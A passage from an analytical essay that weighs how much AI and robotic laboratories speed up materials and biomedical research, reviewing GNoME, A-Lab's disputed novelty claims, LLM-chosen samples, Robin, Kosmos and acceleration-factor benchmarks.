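The best reply is that the 30, 50 and 20% shares apply to a project run by people, whose capacity for thinking is limited. A laboratory without that limit would organise the work differently. Duraisamy concedes that the proportions could change once AI is good enough.

A laboratory that chose its tests better would run fewer of them. If this removed nine tests in ten, the effect on the example would be the same as making every test ten times faster, with no new furnaces. Choosing tests better can also remove whole rounds. In the search with six choices, a model that could reliably rule out eight of the ten options for each choice would leave 64 combinations, which a laboratory with 64 furnaces could test in one round.

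Spending would also shift toward the weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that companies have an incentive to aim their innovation at those tasks. Even without innovation, a laboratory that used to spend half its budget on thinking could spend the savings on experiments. In the formula with σ at 0.5, that doubles *P*, so output rises fourfold rather than twofold. Jones and Tonetti's 19% leaves out such adjustments. If everyone whose cognitive work AI took over, and the equipment they used, could move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, GDP would rise by nearly 80%. Many of them could not, but 19% is surely too low for the long run.

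Laboratories can measure how much an AI's better choices help by counting the experiments it needs and comparing that number with another method's. The limit from scale-up is harder to dismiss. Even if the AI in the example thought a hundred times faster and needed no laboratory tests, the project would go ten times faster only if the time for scale-up and qualification also fell by slightly more than half.

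## What automated research has achieved so far

Several groups have built parts of the system Periodic wants, so their results are evidence for or against some of these arguments. Sometimes AI chooses the experiments and people run them, and sometimes robots make things that people chose, though press coverage tends to call all of these projects autonomous. Outsiders have confirmed the findings of some projects but not others.

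### From predicted crystals to real ones

GNoME, the project Cubuk led at Google DeepMind, was a closed loop that ran entirely on computers. Its software altered known crystals, for instance by swapping one element for a similar one, and a neural network estimated the energy of each new structure. Quantum-mechanical calculations then checked the best candidates, and the results became new training data. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* that after six rounds, more than 80% of the structures the network picked passed the check, up from under 6%.

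The search produced 2.2 million structures that appeared stable when compared with those already in the databases. A crystal counts as stable in this sense if no mixture of other compounds of the same elements has lower energy. The new structures therefore also had to be compared with one another, and only 381,000 remained stable. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, which is encouraging but doesn't show how many of the rest anyone could make or would want to make. The survey *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence that the candidates were at once new, credible and useful.

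A-Lab, at Berkeley, seemed to close the gap between predicting new compounds and making them. In November 2023 its team reported in Nature that robots had made 41 of 58 predicted new compounds in 17 days. After each powder synthesis, software used the diffraction pattern to check whether the target had formed and changed the recipe if it had not.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined each product and concluded that none was new. Some patterns fitted mixtures of known compounds better than the target. The most common problem, in about two thirds of cases, was disorder. A prediction might put two metals in alternating positions, but in a real crystal the metals are often scattered randomly over those positions, and chemists may have reported that disordered version decades ago. An automated search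 described in *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* later found close matches in the main crystal database for all 43 products (the 41 plus two that had needed human help) in a few seconds. A close match doesn't prove that two crystals are the same, but it is a good reason to check further before claiming a discovery.

The A-Lab team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues), whose paper Cubuk co-authored, replied in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They re-analysed the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. They also dropped a compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which leaves 36 successes from 57 targets. This count includes partly disordered versions of a target, so the two sides still disagree about what counts as making the predicted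 compound.

The critics were right about novelty, but A-Lab showed that robots can run this kind of synthesis for weeks and often make roughly the intended compound, which is useful but much less exciting. The identification problem matters even more for Periodic because it plans to train a model on its results, and if software misreads a pattern, the training rewards the model for a compound it never made.

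Physicists at the University of Florida ran a stricter test, published in November as *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026). They took 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so, and melted the ingredients together with an electric arc. People did the laboratory work. Eight targets formed an ordered compound with the right composition, but two of these had a different structure from the one predicted. Three of the eight were already in old papers that the team had missed at first, so people struggle to check novelty too. By the strictest standard, the team made three new materials.

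In some samples the team couldn't tell whether the atoms were ordered. Iron and cobalt scatter X-rays almost identically, so in two samples the peaks that would have revealed their order would have had at most 0.04% of the strongest peak's intensity. Better software for reading diffraction patterns, such as Periodic Neon, would not help much with this problem, and the laboratory would need a different measurement.

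The Florida results also give a rare estimate of how many experiments better planning could eliminate. Eleven of the 34 targets had a low predicted risk of disorder, a calculated energy below that of the competing compounds, and a structure predicted to be stable against atomic vibrations. All eight successes were among those eleven, so testing only those would have cut the experiments by about two-thirds without losing a success. However, the team worked out this rule after seeing the results, and it would probably work less well on new compounds.

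Success also depends a great deal on which compounds researchers try to make. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a well-understood chemical family, and another that tried to make 15 sulfides and selenides and failed every time.

### A-Lab with AI choosing the samples

A-Lab has since given language models much more control. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for solid battery electrolytes among lithium chlorides. Moisture in the air can ruin these compounds, so the robots work inside a sealed, nitrogen-filled box. They made 352 samples between 3 November and 26 December 2025. Researchers designed the first 77 and another 12 later, and AI agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the remaining 263.

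One agent looked for odd results and tried to explain them. A compound containing scandium had conducted poorly after heating at 450 °C, and the agent concluded that the ingredients had not fully reacted. It raised the temperature in steps to 550 °C, and a close relative of the compound then conducted three times as well. The approach was sensible chemistry and the result was among the best of the campaign, but a lithium scandium chloride that chemists reported in 2020 conducts about ten times better.

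Fei and colleagues report that the success rate rose fourfold, from one of the first 75 samples the agents chose (1.33%) to four of the last 75 (5.33%). If the agents had learned nothing, at least four of the five successes would still fall in the later group about 18% of the time. The study also had no comparison group of samples chosen at random or by a chemist during the same weeks. Researchers had picked the study's first 77 samples, and none succeeded, but they chose them partly to test the equipment and provide starting data. The agents may well have learned something, and newer models would probably do better, but these results are weak evidence for either claim.

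Heating was the slowest step, at 21 hours. Measuring out the powders took about 19 minutes per sample, mixing took 20, and grinding and preparation for the X-ray machine took 37. With two furnaces that each hold six samples, the laboratory could in theory fire almost 14 samples a day, but it averaged fewer than seven, probably in part because samples can share a furnace only if they need the same heating programme. An AI that planned its batches around the furnaces might therefore have raised throughput a good deal without new equipment.

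People still sealed each sample under plastic film before it went to the X-ray machine outside the box, and the conductivity tests were only partly automated. Fei and colleagues say they could have automated everything but chose not to because of cost, reliability and flexibility. They also had no instrument that could test one of the agents' leading explanations, which concerned how the metal atoms were arranged.

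### AI scientists that leave the bench to people

FutureHouse, a non-profit in San Francisco, automated the thinking with an AI system called Robin and left the laboratory work to people. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025, *Robin*) prompted it with the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature and suggested helping certain retinal cells clear away debris. It then proposed 30 existing drugs. Researchers tested five of its top-ranked drugs, gave it the data, and then tested ten from its next round of suggestions.

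The best drug was ripasudil, which is used in Japan to treat glaucoma. It increased the cells' uptake of debris 7.5-fold in Robin's analysis and 1.75-fold in a human analysis. Both are increases, but the difference between them would matter a lot to a drug company.

Robin's idea for this type of drug came from a single earlier paper, which had shown a similar compound helping such cells. This supports Amodei's view that useful ideas can go unnoticed in the literature for years. It is less clear that Robin reduced the number of experiments needed, because nobody tested drugs chosen by human specialists for comparison.

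When Nature published the work in May 2026, *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026) highlighted a different drug, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythms and has never been given to a person. The team also reported tests in human retinal stem cells. Any treatment would still have to go through preclinical tests and clinical trials (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026), which Robin does not shorten.

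FutureHouse's commercial spin-off, Edison Scientific, now runs the successor, Kosmos, announced in November 2025 (Rodriques and Hinks, *Kosmos*, 2025). Kosmos does not perform laboratory experiments. A scientist gives it a dataset and a goal, and it works for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it writes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers.

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had independent scientists check 102 statements from three reports by Kosmos, their AI scientist. The scientists judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for statements drawn from the literature, but only 57.9% for those that combined the two into an interpretation. The last figure is rough because the percentages imply that it rests on only 19 statements, 11 of them accurate. It still matters, because an AI scientist has to interpret results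 to choose its next experiment. Collaborators estimated that a run did the equivalent of about six months of their own research. The time needed to find the inaccurate fifth of the statements would reduce that saving.

In one run, Kosmos faced a question that reasoning alone couldn't settle. Given chemical measurements from the brains of cooled mice, it reached the same main conclusion as the researchers who had collected the data, that the brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It then tried to rule out that the brains were making new ones. But the data recorded amounts at one moment, and settling the question would take measurements over time. A better model could have identified this limitation, but someone would still have had to do the experiment.

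### AI in charge of the equipment

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a laboratory automation company, left less of the work to people by connecting an OpenAI agent to Ginkgo's robots. The agent looked for cheaper ways to make proteins without living cells. Over several rounds and more than 36,000 different reactions, it cut the cost by 40% compared with a published benchmark, as Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports from the team's preprint.

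This is a real improvement on a practical problem, and it took a very large number of tests. Each Ginkgo plate holds 384 tiny samples, while an A-Lab furnace holds six. The result shows what AI can do when experiments are cheap and easy to run in parallel. It is much less clear whether the agent would have found anything with the few hundred samples a furnace laboratory makes in two months.

Lila Sciences, which like Periodic trains its own model on its own laboratory data, says it developed an experimental cancer treatment that engineers immune cells inside the patient's body, at roughly 1% of the cost of the leading effort. Scientific American describes this as a company case study, and the claim deserves little weight until outsiders can examine the costs and the treatment. Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it would open an automated laboratory in Britain in 2026 to research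 materials, including superconductors. The company does not seem to have published any results from the laboratory.

Running experiments faster has not by itself removed the delays later in drug development. Recursion, a drug company in Salt Lake City, can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week on cells. Several of its drug candidates have reached clinical trials, where they face the same wait as other companies' candidates.

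A-Lab's robots also need human help. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out during the night, the robots often can't recover by themselves. A graduate student gets an alert, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed. People also maintain the machines and set the direction of the research. Having one student watch the laboratory all night takes much less work than having several students work in it, but the size of the reduction in work depends on how often the student has to get up, and A-Lab has not published that figure.

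Scientific American also reports that A-Lab works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. That is hard to reconcile with the battery campaign. At a hundredth of the campaign's pace, a researcher would make one sample every fifteen days, and a chemist with a furnace can easily work faster. The figure may refer to other equipment or to a single step.

### How many experiments AI saves

The most direct measure is the acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a stated comparison method needs to reach a result, divided by the number an AI-guided search needs to reach the same result. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published values and found a median of six, with a wide range. The factor tends to be higher when a search involves more variables.

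In the earlier example of a ten-year materials project, with thinking a hundred times faster, needing six times fewer tests would cut the total to just under three years. But the comparison is often with random choice or a regular grid, and no competent chemist searches at random. A chemist's advantage over random search probably grows with the number of variables. Against a good chemist, the median factor might be two, or close to one.

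An acceleration factor also measures savings in experiments rather than days. Suppose a random search needs 600 samples and runs 60 at a time, while an AI needs only 100 but runs five at a time so that it can learn from each batch. The AI has an acceleration factor of six, but if each batch takes two days, it finishes in 40 days and the random search finishes in 20.

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a much-cited 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student, reported that AI had helped industrial scientists discover 44% more materials. It was the best-known evidence from ordinary companies, but MIT disowned the paper in May 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data.

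| Project | Who chose the experiments | Who ran them | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, 2023 | People chose the targets, software adjusted the recipes | Robots | Chemists rejected the novelty; reviewers assessed the re-analysis |
| A-Lab, 2025 | AI, for 263 of 352 samples | Robots, with some handling by people | None known |
| Robin | AI, with people picking from its list | People | Peer review, but no known replication |
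| Kosmos | AI, analysing existing data | No new experiments | Scientists supported 79% of the statements they checked |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | AI | Robots | None known |
| Periodic | AI and people, in undisclosed shares | Robots and staff | Nothing public to check |

None of these projects combined AI choosing the experiments, robots running them and outsiders confirming a useful new material. This may be partly because language models capable of running an experimental campaign have existed for only a year or two.

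The most useful missing measurement is a comparison between an AI and a skilled chemist who have the same robots, starting data and number of samples, much as TasteVal did with computing experiments. At A-Lab's recent pace, 263 samples chosen by a chemist would take about six weeks, which is not a strong reason to skip the comparison. Laboratories could also publish the time from choosing a sample to having a usable result, and the hours of human work per hundred samples. They must already have most of these numbers in their logs.
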